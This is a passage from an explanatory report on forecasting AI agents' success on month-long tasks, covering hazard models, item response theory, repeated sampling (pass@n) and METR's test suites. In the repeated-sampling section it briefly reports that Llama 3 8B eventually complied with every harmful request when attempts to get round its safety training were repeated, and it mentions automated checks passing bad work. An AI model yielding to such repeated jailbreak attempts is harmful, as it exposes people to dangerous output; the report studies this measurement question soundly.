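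Two other studies support the same conclusion. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved in three out of three attempts and put several of them in one prompt. With ten graduate-level science questions in a prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about seven percentage points on questions it had reliably solved one at a time. In the median case across the open models and datasets, each problem in a prompt of ten received less than a third of the reasoning it got alone. Accuracy fell most on the problems that needed the most reasoning and did not fall on simple factual questions. Reduced reasoning cannot fully explain Zhao's result, because Qwen3-8B wrote more text per step on the longer chains.

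Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a dictionary that the prompt supplied. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, got half its runs wrong within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual steps fell as the run continued. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain chosen numbers of errors. The more errors a model saw in its own past answers, the more new ones it made, though models that reason before answering did not have this problem. This effect does not directly change a survival curve that ends at the first error, because it begins only after one. But accuracy also fell somewhat when the record was free of errors, which means the hazard rose. Both effects could matter for agents on long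 projects, which make and repair many errors.

None of these tests resembles a month of software work. Zhao's covers two small models doing one kind of arithmetic without tools, and an agent with a command line would do the sums with a short program. There is also no agreed way to convert a 48-step request into human working time. The experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail badly, even when the early steps are identical by design. It is plausible, but not known, that long agent tasks are harder from the first hour, since a month-long project usually starts with more code and a longer specification than an afternoon's repair.

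### What METR's repeated runs suggest

Zhao applied the two-run method to both public releases of METR's results. For models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the estimates of k ranged from 2.2 to 4.1 in the older release and from 1.3 to 2.8 in the newer one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was 1.9, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 3.4. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the models become more likely to fail as a task goes on, which is the opposite of Ord's conclusion.

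The result depends on which data are included. The table shows how many leading models have a 95% interval entirely above k = 1, out of those for which Zhao could make an estimate.

| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All tasks weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks of four hours or less | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
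| Only tasks with times measured on humans | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | no estimate | 0 of 6 |

The second row addresses the possibility that runs launched together share a faulty server or some other accident. Their results would then agree for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, and the method would wrongly count that agreement as a rising hazard. Zhao found no clear sign of such a link, but the test would usually not detect a modest one.

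The last two rows are more troubling. In the newer release, the result disappears when the analysis uses only tasks with measured human times, and also when it uses only tasks with estimated ones. This is partly because smaller samples widen the intervals, but the central estimates also move towards a constant hazard. Across all models in that release, the median estimate corresponds to k of about 1.5 with all tasks, 1.3 with measured times and 1.0 with estimated times. Random error in the human times would normally hide a rising hazard rather than create one. But combining two sets of tasks with different success curves can bias the estimate in either direction, and Zhao could not determine whether it had done so here.

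The evidence for a falling hazard is weaker still. Across more than 600 combinations of model and specification, no interval for k was entirely below 1. The method might have missed a gentle decline, but METR's runs provide no evidence of one once the analysis allows for differences between tasks.

An anonymous paper under review for the ICLR 2027 conference, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, independently reached a similar result. According to Zhao, it estimates the distribution of frailty without assuming a particular form and finds corrected shapes above 1 in METR's data. The agreement is only limited reassurance, because both analyses use METR's runs and assume that difficulty does not change with length. The anonymous paper acknowledges that data of this kind cannot be used to test that assumption.

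It also shows how much the assumption affects the estimate of k. If the hazard grows as a power of task length, the method's estimate is the sum of that power and the true k. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but tasks twice as long have twice the hazard per hour. The true k is 1, but the method gives 2, close to the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's results therefore fit equally well whether the hazard rises as the agent works or is constant within each task but higher on longer tasks.

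### Very long tasks under a mixture

An evaluator who wants the average success rate on month-long (160-hour) tasks does not need to know which explanation is right. The success curve may predict that average well whether the hazard rate falls during a task or tasks merely differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulty at 160 hours continues the pattern at shorter lengths. Uncertainty about the explanation therefore does not weaken the estimate of roughly 1% to 7% for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

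The curve is no evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it runs. Someone watching a run on an unfamiliar project should still become more optimistic as it survives, because survival suggests that the project is one of the easy ones. If they already know how hard the project is for the agent, for example from a hundred earlier failures, they learn little from the run's survival. In the two-group example, a run that has reached hour 50 of a task known to be hard still faces a hazard of 6% per hour, rather than the pooled 2.2%.

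The answer also affects how somebody might improve the odds. If hazards rise within a run, or if a large input makes every step harder, dividing a project into short tasks could raise the success rate substantially, as restarting from step 24 did for Qwen3-8B. Zhao points out that this requires a correct intermediate result. That result is easy to supply in arithmetic, but midway through a research project there may be nobody who can tell whether the work so far is sound.

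The two explanations differ most in which tasks the rare successes fall on. If each task has a constant hazard, the log-logistic agent with a 12-hour horizon and β = 1 has an average success rate of 7% on 160-hour tasks, but a rate of about one in ten thousand on a task of median difficulty. The easiest tenth of tasks account for 78% of its successes. If the agent completes a 160-hour task once, a second attempt at the same task succeeds about half the time. With k = 2, the second attempt would succeed 72% of the time.

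## What does item response theory add to the estimate?

An agent's success rate on month-long tasks depends on how much those tasks vary in difficulty, and human completion times alone can't show that. Item response theory (IRT) estimates each task's difficulty by looking at which agents solved it. Examiners use the same methods to compare students who took different exams.

### From a school test to METR's formula

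Suppose a class takes a maths test and some pupils happen to get harder questions, so that counting correct answers would be unfair. IRT gives each pupil an ability A and each question a difficulty D, and assumes that only the gap between them matters:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(A − D))

This is the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model. A pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The logarithm of the odds, or logit, is ability minus difficulty, A − D, so each extra unit of ability multiplies a pupil's odds on every question by e, about 2.7. Fitting the model sets all the abilities and difficulties together to make the observed answers as probable as possible. A question that only the best pupils answer correctly gets a high difficulty.

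The two-parameter model adds a discrimination c for each question, which sets how sharply it separates strong pupils from weak ones:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−c(A − D))

Discrimination matters most for rare successes. A pupil whose ability is seven units below a question's difficulty answers it correctly about once in 1,100 attempts if the question's discrimination, c, is 1, but 15% of the time if c is 0.25.

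METR's success curve has the same form, with ln h as the ability, ln t as the difficulty and β as the discrimination. METR uses human time as the measure of difficulty, so the curve assigns the same difficulty to all tasks of the same length. METR also fits each agent separately, so one agent's results on a task don't affect the predictions for another. In its March note, METR said it had not yet thoroughly explored refinements such as letting a task's difficulty differ from its human time.

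### Converting human time into difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian made that refinement, using the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. Their first model keeps the logistic formula but replaces log human time with a function, f, that converts human time into difficulty for AIs. The function is a spline, a chain of smooth curve segments, constrained only so that difficulty can't fall as tasks get longer. All the AIs share the same f and β.

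The second model is a full IRT model, in which the difficulty of a task is

D = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

Similar tasks from one family share a family effect, and the task effect covers what is specific to a single task. Both effects follow normal distributions whose spread can change with task length. An agent may also be unusually good or bad at one task given its general ability, so Nguyen and Fithian let the success probability of each agent-task pairing vary around the predicted value according to a beta distribution. The number of successes in several runs is then beta-binomial. This leaves the predicted average unchanged but accounts for the agreement between repeated runs, so that eight identical results count for less than eight independent ones would.

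The difficulties can't be observed, so the fitting alternates between two steps. The first uses the current guesses for f and the abilities to work out which difficulties are plausible for each task, given who solved it. The second re-estimates f and the abilities from those difficulties. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing much. This is called an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm.

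The resulting f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Three-minute and 20-minute tasks, for example, were about equally hard for the AIs. Raising the horizon tenfold from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it another tenfold, to five hours.

To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. They judged the predictions on 12 measures, using four scores under each of three ways of weighting the tasks. Both new models did better on all 12 than the baseline, which was METR's formula with a shared β.

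The improvement came mostly from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, whose 50% point falls in the flat region. For the strongest AIs, the three fitted curves nearly coincide. The improvement was also mainly at success probabilities above 40%, so it isn't evidence that IRT predicts rare successes better. The abilities in the second model, once rescaled, account for 99.6% of the variation in METR's log horizons. IRT therefore changes little when estimating a leading agent's 50% horizon. It is more useful for estimating how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

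### Typical and average success

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) estimated how much difficulty varies among tasks that take humans the same amount of time. Moss fitted a two-parameter model in which a task's difficulty rises linearly with the log of human time, plus a random residual for each task. A task one standard deviation harder than expected for its length is about as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long, and a task two standard deviations harder is like one about 23 times as long.

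With a spread that large, two success rates need to be distinguished. Typical success is the rate on a task of ordinary difficulty for its length. Average success, which Moss calls "marginal", is the rate on a task drawn at random from all those of that length. The two are equal at 50%, because easier tasks raise the average as much as harder ones lower it. When typical success is 80%, average success is lower, because an unusually easy task can raise the rate by at most 20 percentage points, while an unusually hard one can lower it by nearly 80. Moss put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 21 minutes for typical success and 0.8 minutes for average success. METR's figure was 15 minutes. Across models, Moss described the gap between the two definitions as roughly tenfold.

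Moss at first took METR's published horizons to describe typical success. Thomas Kwa of METR objected in a comment on the post that METR's curve includes every run on every task of a given length, so it is closer to average success. Moss withdrew the claim but doubted that METR's figure matched either definition.

The tenfold gap is probably too large, and the residuals alone cannot explain it. If they are normally distributed with the spread Moss reports, averaging over them can shorten the 80% horizon by at most a factor of 3.7, however steep the typical curve is. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in discrimination, since a task with low discrimination pulls every agent's success rate towards 50%. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a different Bayesian IRT model. Its average 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's, whereas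 Moss's were a small fraction of METR's.

Barry suspected that Moss's spread was inflated by tasks whose human times are only estimates. METR's March note found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time, and 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three. On those figures, errors in human time could account for nearly half the variance of Moss's residuals on tasks with estimated times, and about an eighth on tasks that two people completed. Korenblit, a data science student who added measurement error to Moss's model, found that very large errors in human timings are more common than a normal distribution would predict.

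### The average in the tail

When successes are rare, the effect is reversed, and the average success rate across tasks is higher than the rate on a typical task. A harder task can lower a 0.1% success rate only to zero, while a much easier one can raise it to 5% or 30%.

Take a class of tasks on which an agent's typical success is 0.1%. The logit is ln(0.001/0.999), or −6.9. Suppose difficulty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 on the logit scale, and let z be the number of standard deviations by which a task is easier than usual. Average success is then

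∫ [1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 2z))] · φ(z) dz

where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the normal density and the integral runs over all z. The bracket is the success rate on a task of a given difficulty, and φ(z) weights it by how common such tasks are. Numerical integration gives 0.64%, more than six times the typical rate.

We can roughly check the answer by hand. When success is rare, its probability is nearly equal to its odds, which are 0.001 × e^(2z). The average of e^(2z) over a standard normal distribution is e^2, or about 7.4, so the answer should be about 0.74%. This is slightly too high because odds, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1.

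Most of the average comes from a few unusually easy tasks. The agent succeeds 0.7% of the time on a task one standard deviation easier than usual, 5% at two standard deviations and 29% at three. The easiest 2.3% of tasks supply 43% of all successes, and the easiest tenth supply 73%. The harder half supply less than 3%. (In survival models, frailty has the same effect.)

For a typical curve with β = 1.3, Moss's residuals imply a spread of about 2 on the logit scale. The table applies this spread to an agent with a 12-hour horizon. The last column is a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8, whose steepness at 12 hours almost exactly matches that of the average curve.

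| Human time of task | Typical success | Average success | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| 2,000 hours | 0.13% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Fitting METR's formula to this agent's results would give roughly the right average success rate for month-long tasks, but twice the right rate for year-long ones. Mixing tasks of different difficulty makes the curve shallow near the 50% horizon. At much longer task lengths, the average can be at most 7.4 times the typical rate, so it has to fall as steeply as the typical curve, but the fitted log-logistic curve with β = 0.8 keeps its shallow slope.

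### How much depends on the assumed spread

These figures are only as reliable as the assumed distribution of difficulty. If the typical success rate is still 0.1%, the average success rate is 0.16% when difficulty has a standard deviation of 1, and 2.5% when it has a standard deviation of 3.

The average success rate also depends on the shape of the difficulty distribution. With the standard deviation still at 2, the average is 0.37% if half the tasks are easier than the midpoint by 2 and half are harder by 2. It is 0.96% under a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme tasks than a normal one. The relative differences are much larger when success is rarer. If the success rate on a task of middling difficulty is one in a million, the average is about four in a million for the two groups, seven for the normal distribution and 79 for the Laplace.

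METR's suite has too few tasks to choose between these shapes. Among 228 tasks, about five should be at least two standard deviations easier than usual for their length. The 30 longest would probably include one or none. Barry recalled that only about five of those 30 had human times from people who completed them, so a long task that looks unusually easy may have an inflated human time. In its note, METR expects this to be common, because the highest recorded times are disproportionately ones that came out too high.

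Discrimination is another source of uncertainty. If one long task in twenty had a discrimination of 0.25 instead of 1, those tasks would contribute about 0.75 percentage points to the average in the worked example, more than the entire 0.64%. Models that give every task the same discrimination, such as Nguyen and Fithian's, exclude this possibility by assumption.

### The conversion curve beyond 30 hours

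To predict success on a month-long task, an IRT model also needs the value of f at 160 hours, but Nguyen and Fithian's data end at 30 hours. They see no reason in advance to expect f to stay on the straight line for longer tasks, and they sketch a hypothetical f that flattens and then steepens again after the first day. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is already one such departure from the line.

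If f is a straight line, the agent with a 12-hour horizon and β = 1 succeeds on 7% of 160-hour tasks. If f were flat from 30 hours onwards, the success rate would be 29%, the same as at 30 hours. If f were twice as steep from 30 hours onwards, the rate would be 1.4%.

METR's November update should help because, according to Newsroom America, it adds tasks that METR estimates would take humans far longer than those in the original suite. The task lengths will still rest partly on guesses about human time. For the existing tasks, ErnestScribbler's reanalysis finds that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would move horizons by a factor of 2.3.

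Another approach is to infer a task's length from agents' results. *BRIDGE* (2026) fits a two-parameter model across several benchmarks, finds that difficulty rises linearly with log human time, and uses this relationship to assign human times to tasks that nobody has timed. This would avoid paying experts to spend a month on a task. However, the method assumes the linear relationship in question here, and it works only for tasks that some agent can solve.

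### Capability indices and the single ability number

If ability is a single number, evaluators can estimate it from any mixture of tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is the two-parameter model, with a whole benchmark in place of each question and a score between 0 and 1 as the outcome. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Individual values don't translate into hours or any other quantity, and Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test.

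Such an index is useful for tracking the pace of progress. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR found that the company's models had improved on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

Item response theory is much less useful for rare successes. The benchmarks WeirdML, which sets unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, which sets visual puzzles, have the same difficulty on Epoch's scale, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so a model at 120 on that scale would be expected to score 12% on the first and 0.5% on the second. Before fitting, Epoch also replaces every score below 0.1% with 0.1% and every score above 99.9% with 99.9%, because its statistical model cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%. A success rate of zero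 therefore enters the index as the same number as a success rate of one in a thousand. The treatment of 100% scores also affects the results (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*).

Real agents also have uneven abilities. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to about seven without the tasks whose text is public. METR traced most of this drop to RE-Bench. One of the eight-hour research tasks in RE-Bench is to train a small chat model. Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded at it and Claude Opus 4.5 never did, though both scored zero on a public HCAST task. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR noted that Opus 4.6 seemed especially good at optimisation problems. A single ability number would underestimate this agent's success rate on a long optimisation project and overestimate it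 on other kinds of work.

The differences between fields are larger. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In general computer use, such as operating office programs through a screen, the time a task takes a person only loosely predicts how well agents do on it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that 76% of tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that take under half an hour. A conversion curve fitted to software tasks would greatly underestimate the difficulty of those short tasks.

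### What pooling across agents repairs

Fitting all the agents together reduces some of the noise in METR's method. A shared β varies less than one estimated from a single agent's results, and a few odd failures on very short tasks can no longer flatten one agent's curve. If most agents solve a task listed at 20 hours, the fit still gives it a low difficulty.

Pooling can also help predict rare successes by weaker agents. Suppose a strong agent solves a task in half its runs, and a weaker agent's ability is 6.9 logits lower. The one-parameter model predicts that the weaker agent will solve the task once in a thousand runs, even though it may never have solved it in testing. An evaluator could check that prediction by running the weaker agent several thousand times. Nguyen and Fithian's cross-validation can't replace this check, because none of their 12 measures isolates success rates this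 low.

There are no results from a stronger agent to help calibrate the strongest one. When every agent fails a task, the results put a lower limit on its difficulty but no upper limit, so the estimate depends on the task's human time, the conversion curve and the assumed spread. Adding more weak agents does not help, because they fail the task too. Pooling results across agents also does not correct errors that affect all the agents alike, such as a suite with too many tasks of a kind that AI companies train on, or a scoring program that accepts the same wrong answer from every agent.

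## Does trying again turn a low success rate into a likely success?

Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts at month-long tasks. If it has a 2% chance on every task, running it 100 times on one task will probably produce at least one success. If instead it always completes the same 2% of tasks and never completes the others, repeating a task doesn't improve the odds of success.

### At least one success, or all successes

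Evaluators summarise repeated attempts in two ways. The measure pass@n is the probability that at least one of n attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^n is the probability that all n succeed. If the agent's success rate on the task is p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@n = 1 − (1 − p)^n

pass^n = p^n

For a project that needs to succeed only once, the relevant quantity is pass@n. For a class of tasks, evaluators calculate each quantity for every task, then average the results. Putting the average success rate into the formulas gives the right answer only if p is the same for every task.

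The table compares three classes of tasks with the same average success rate, 2%. In the middle column, success rates vary according to a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters here are a = 0.02 and b = 0.98, which give an average of a/(a + b), or 2%. About three-quarters of these tasks have a success rate below one in a million, and 1.4% have a success rate above 50%.

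| Measure | 2% chance on every task | Beta distribution | One task in fifty always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| pass@10 | 18% | 6% | 2% |
| pass@100 | 87% | 10% | 2% |
| pass@1,000 | nearly 100% | 14% | 2% |
| pass^2 | 0.04% | 1% | 2% |

In the first column, pass@100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. For a beta distribution, the probability that all n attempts fail is B(a, b + n)/B(a, b), where B is the beta function. With these parameters it simplifies to

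(1 − 0.02/1) × (1 − 0.02/2) × … × (1 − 0.02/n)

Each bracket is the chance that an attempt fails if all the earlier ones failed. The first attempt has a 2% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 1% chance, and if the first 99 fail, the hundredth has only a 0.02% chance. The chance falls because each failure makes it more likely that the task is one the agent can't do.

### Where real agents fall

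METR's data lie between the extremes. But the 83% agreement that Nguyen and Fithian found between repeated runs covers all agents and task lengths, and agreement is less informative when success is rare. An agent with a 2% chance of success on every task would fail all six of six attempts 89% of the time, so six failures aren't enough to tell whether the agent never solves a task or solves it occasionally.

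A second measurement uses pass^4, the probability that four runs of a task all succeed. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría (2026) found that the task length at which pass^4 is 50% is 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's older data release, and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one. The two lengths would be equal if the agent solved each task either every time or never. If every task of a given length had the same success rate, the pass^4 horizon would be 5.3 times shorter, assuming a log-logistic curve with β = 1, because a 50% chance of four successes in a row requires a success rate of 84% per run. These figures, too, mostly describe tasks near the 50% horizon.

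Some agents solve many tasks only occasionally. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), agents that work through a command line had eight attempts at each task. One agent, trained on relatively short stretches of example runs, solved 24 tasks at least once, but 15 of those only once or twice. It succeeded 78 times in total, so it must have solved the other nine tasks in at least five of the eight attempts on average. Training on longer stretches mostly made occasional successes repeatable and added few new isolated ones.

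The survival models give a rough answer for month-long tasks. The agent with a 12-hour horizon and β = 1 succeeds in 7% of attempts at 160-hour tasks. If each task has its own constant hazard, the success rates follow a beta distribution with a = 12/160 = 0.075 and b = 1. With 100 attempts at each task, the agent would then complete 32% of the tasks at least once. If the within-task shape k is 2, which implies more agreement between runs, it would complete about 17%. If every task had the same 7% chance of success, it would complete 99.9%.

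### What repeated sampling has achieved

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled language models up to 10,000 times per problem in *Large Language Monkeys*. They also tested an agent built on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. The agent solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

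That was a large gain without any retraining, but far smaller than the average success rate would suggest. If the agent had a 15.9% chance of solving each issue, 17 attempts would have solved about 95% of them. A smaller model, Gemma-2B, went from solving 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. If its chance had been the same on every problem, it would have solved 86%. The gap between 7.1% and 86% is close to the one in the table between 10% and 87%.

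Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the slow growth. The chance of having no success on a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which they confirmed in the data. The average of this chance over all problems often falls only as a power of the number of attempts, because a few problems with tiny success rates make up more and more of the failures. They proved that the power depends on how many problems have success rates near zero. If success rates follow a beta distribution, the power is the distribution's parameter a, so with a = 0.02, making ten times as many attempts removes less than 5% of the remaining failures. The average falls faster without such a group of very hard problems. For example, Llama 3 8B eventually complied with every harmful request in a test that repeatedly tried to get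 round its safety training.

*FC-SWE* (2026) found the same diminishing returns on longer agent tasks, though with far fewer attempts. It tested software agents on 500 tasks. The untrained agent solved 27.9% with one attempt, 36.3% with two and 55.5% with seven. The second attempt added 8.4 percentage points, while the seventh added 2.5. If every task had the same 27.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, seven attempts would have solved 90%. After the researchers trained the agent with a method designed around failed attempts, it solved 41.7% with one attempt and 66.7% with seven. Its lead over the untrained agent shrank from 13.8 points to 11.2. When they combined three series of 11 attempts each, the trained agent solved 78.8% and the untrained agent 73.2%, a lead of only 5.6 points. Much of the training benefit therefore came on tasks that the untrained agent could already solve with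 enough attempts.

An agent might also learn from its failures. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) gave an agent up to four attempts at each of 87 command-line tasks. After each failure, a second AI system received the record of the attempt and could change the agent's stored guidance. The agent solved 53 tasks, or 60.9%, which was 26.4 percentage points more than with a single attempt. But it solved 51 with four attempts and no such learning, and a difference of two tasks could easily be chance.

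### Predicting many attempts from a few

Nobody has published 10,000 attempts at a month-long task, so an estimate of pass@1,000 for such tasks has to come from fewer runs. The usual method was to measure pass@n for small n and extend a straight line on logarithmic scales. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this often predicted pass rates above 100%. They instead fitted a beta distribution of success rates to the number of successes on each problem, and allocated most attempts to the problems with the fewest successes. Their predictions came closest to the true values, which they calculated from 10,000 attempts per problem. However, they tested only short problems in mathematics, competitive programming and harmful requests. Their method also assumes that each attempt is a fresh start.

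A good record on short problems does not make the prediction safe elsewhere. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that n runs per task generally cannot determine pass@k for any k larger than n, even with an unlimited number of tasks. The reason is visible with three attempts. The chance that all three fail is

(1 − p)³ = 1 − 3p + 3p² − p³

so its average over tasks depends on the averages of p, p² and p³. Two runs per task reveal the first two averages (the second is pass^2) but not the third. The 2% example is the extreme case. With one run per task, the three columns of the table produce identical data, yet their values of pass@100 are 87%, 10% and 2%.

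Singh and Singh measured this uncertainty using the 10,000-attempt data from Brown and colleagues. With 16 runs per problem, Llama-3-70B's results on a set of mathematics problems were consistent with it leaving anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6% of them unsolved after 1,000 attempts at each. The true figure was 3.1%. With 64 runs per problem, the range narrowed to between 3.08% and 3.19%. Adding more problems would not have narrowed the 16-run range, because the calculation already assumed an unlimited number of them.

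The beta distribution did not reliably predict the remaining failures. Fitted to 64 runs per problem, it overestimated them on mathematics problems by 33% for one model and 43% for another. On a set of easier school problems, it underestimated them by a factor of at least 85. Almost all the failures in that set came from one problem that the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts, while it solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve fitted to the easy problems would not have predicted the hard one. For month-long tasks, the more worrying error is overestimating failures, when a handful of tasks with success rates around one in a thousand look impossible after six or eight runs.

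### Recognising the success

A hundred attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which one worked. In the command-line experiment, a hidden program checked each attempt and stopped the agent at the first success. Mathematical proofs written in a formal language can also be checked reliably. For other work, someone has to find the good result among the hundred.

Brown and colleagues found that the share of mathematics problems for which Llama-3-8B produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. When they chose the final answer automatically, either by taking the most common one or by using a second model to score the answers, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting is especially unsuited to rare successes, since an answer that appears once in a hundred attempts will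 lose the vote unless the wrong answers are even more scattered.

Automated tests can pass bad work, too. Human maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's automated tests, according to METR research described in emptysqua.re's *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. As with undetected cheating, these false passes do more harm when success is rare. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time and a test accepts every genuine success and 5% of failures, a hundred attempts produce on average one genuine success and about five false ones. Further attempts add both kinds in the same proportion.

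Agents are of limited help in sorting their successful attempts from their failed ones. Princeton researchers who track agent reliability found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average accuracy better than earlier models' did, but that recent models are no better at telling which tasks they will solve and which they will fail.

### Cost per success

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. When somebody checks every attempt,

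cost per success = (cost of a run + cost of checking it) / p

At a 1% success rate and $100 per run, each success costs $10,000 on average. Paying an expert $100 an hour to spend an hour checking each result raises that to $20,000. Paying the same expert to do a 160-hour task would cost $16,000. Whether rare successes are worth pursuing can therefore depend on having a cheap automatic check.

Repeated attempts with a cheap agent can cost less than single attempts with a better one. At 2024 prices, Brown and colleagues paid $0.0072 per attempt with DeepSeek's model and $0.17 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, or 12 cents per solved issue, while one Claude attempt per issue solved 26.7% for $51, or 64 cents per solved issue. Each additional solved issue costs more as the easy ones run out. At the same price per attempt, going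 from five DeepSeek attempts per issue to 250 would cost another $529 and solve about 79 more issues, at nearly $7 each.

A fixed amount of computing can also be used for fewer, longer runs. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that the best number of attempts on RE-Bench's research tasks depended on the agent. Starting again helps when the time to success is heavy-tailed, meaning that some runs finish quickly while others get stuck for a very long time. Another approach is to pause at intervals and start several new runs from the most promising one so far. In one experiment, this did better than a single run or choosing among independent runs with the same amount of computing, but it requires a way to judge unfinished work.

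The formula also assumes that p is known for the task in question. Somebody who would be satisfied with any success from the 2% class can try each task once and expect about one success per 50 runs, whichever column of the table is right. For somebody who needs one particular task done, the chance of success depends on which column is right. After 100 failures on that task, the next attempt still has a 2% chance if every task is equally hard, about a 1 in 5,000 chance under the beta distribution, and no chance if the agent either always or never solves a given task.

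## Can present test suites support an estimate of the tail?

The longest task in METR's suite takes a human 30 hours. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but a month-long task is still more than five times as long as the longest one, and a year-long task nearly 70 times as long.

Few of the long tasks provide much information about rare successes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that take humans more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

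The longer tasks in METR's November update are useful only if their human times are roughly right. An appendix by Kinniment and colleagues covers difficulty estimation and baselining, METR's term for timing people on the tasks. Timing two people on a 160-hour task takes two months of skilled work in total, even if both finish. If the new estimates are only as good as the old ones, which were mostly within a factor of four, a task listed at 160 hours could easily take 40 hours or 640. An agent with a 12-hour horizon and β = 1 would complete 23% of 40-hour tasks and 2% of 640-hour ones.

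The longest tasks in a suite also have to get longer as agents improve. A 30-hour task is 2.5 times the horizon of an agent like Claude Opus 4.6, but it is shorter than the horizon of an agent at 40 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the longest tasks must double in length at the same pace to cover as much of the tail as before.

It is also unclear what a month-long test task should look like. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that a project lasting months, unlike an hour of debugging, can be and usually is split usefully among several workers. She suspects that many such projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. A colleague of hers proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Cotra also points out that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, and ported a large game, imperfectly but better than expected from their measured horizons.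 She puts the horizon on such precisely specified software above 100 hours. The success rate on "month-long tasks" therefore depends on how many of them resemble writing a compiler. METR, in its March note, names the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons.

### How short tasks affect long predictions

With so few long tasks, results on short tasks strongly influence the fitted tail. The fitting procedure scores a curve by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the curve gave to the observed results. A failure adds ln(0.5), or −0.7, if the predicted success rate was 50%, and ln(0.001), or −6.9, if it was 99.9%. Agents occasionally fail trivial tasks, and because the curve has only two adjustable parameters, the fit accommodates these failures mostly by becoming shallower. This raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks, and there are no results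 beyond 30 hours to lower it again.

Alexander Barry, who wrote the March note, showed this by editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes. The edited results were at least as good as the real ones on every task, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

The effect on the tail is much larger. The 50% and 80% horizons together determine β, which is about 0.6 for the real data and a little under 1 for the edited data. With the edited data, the predicted success rate on year-long tasks falls from about 5% to 0.5%. So about nine-tenths of the fitted curve's predicted success on year-long tasks is due to the agent's failures on some tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes.

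A mistake in METR's code had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026 the fit included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

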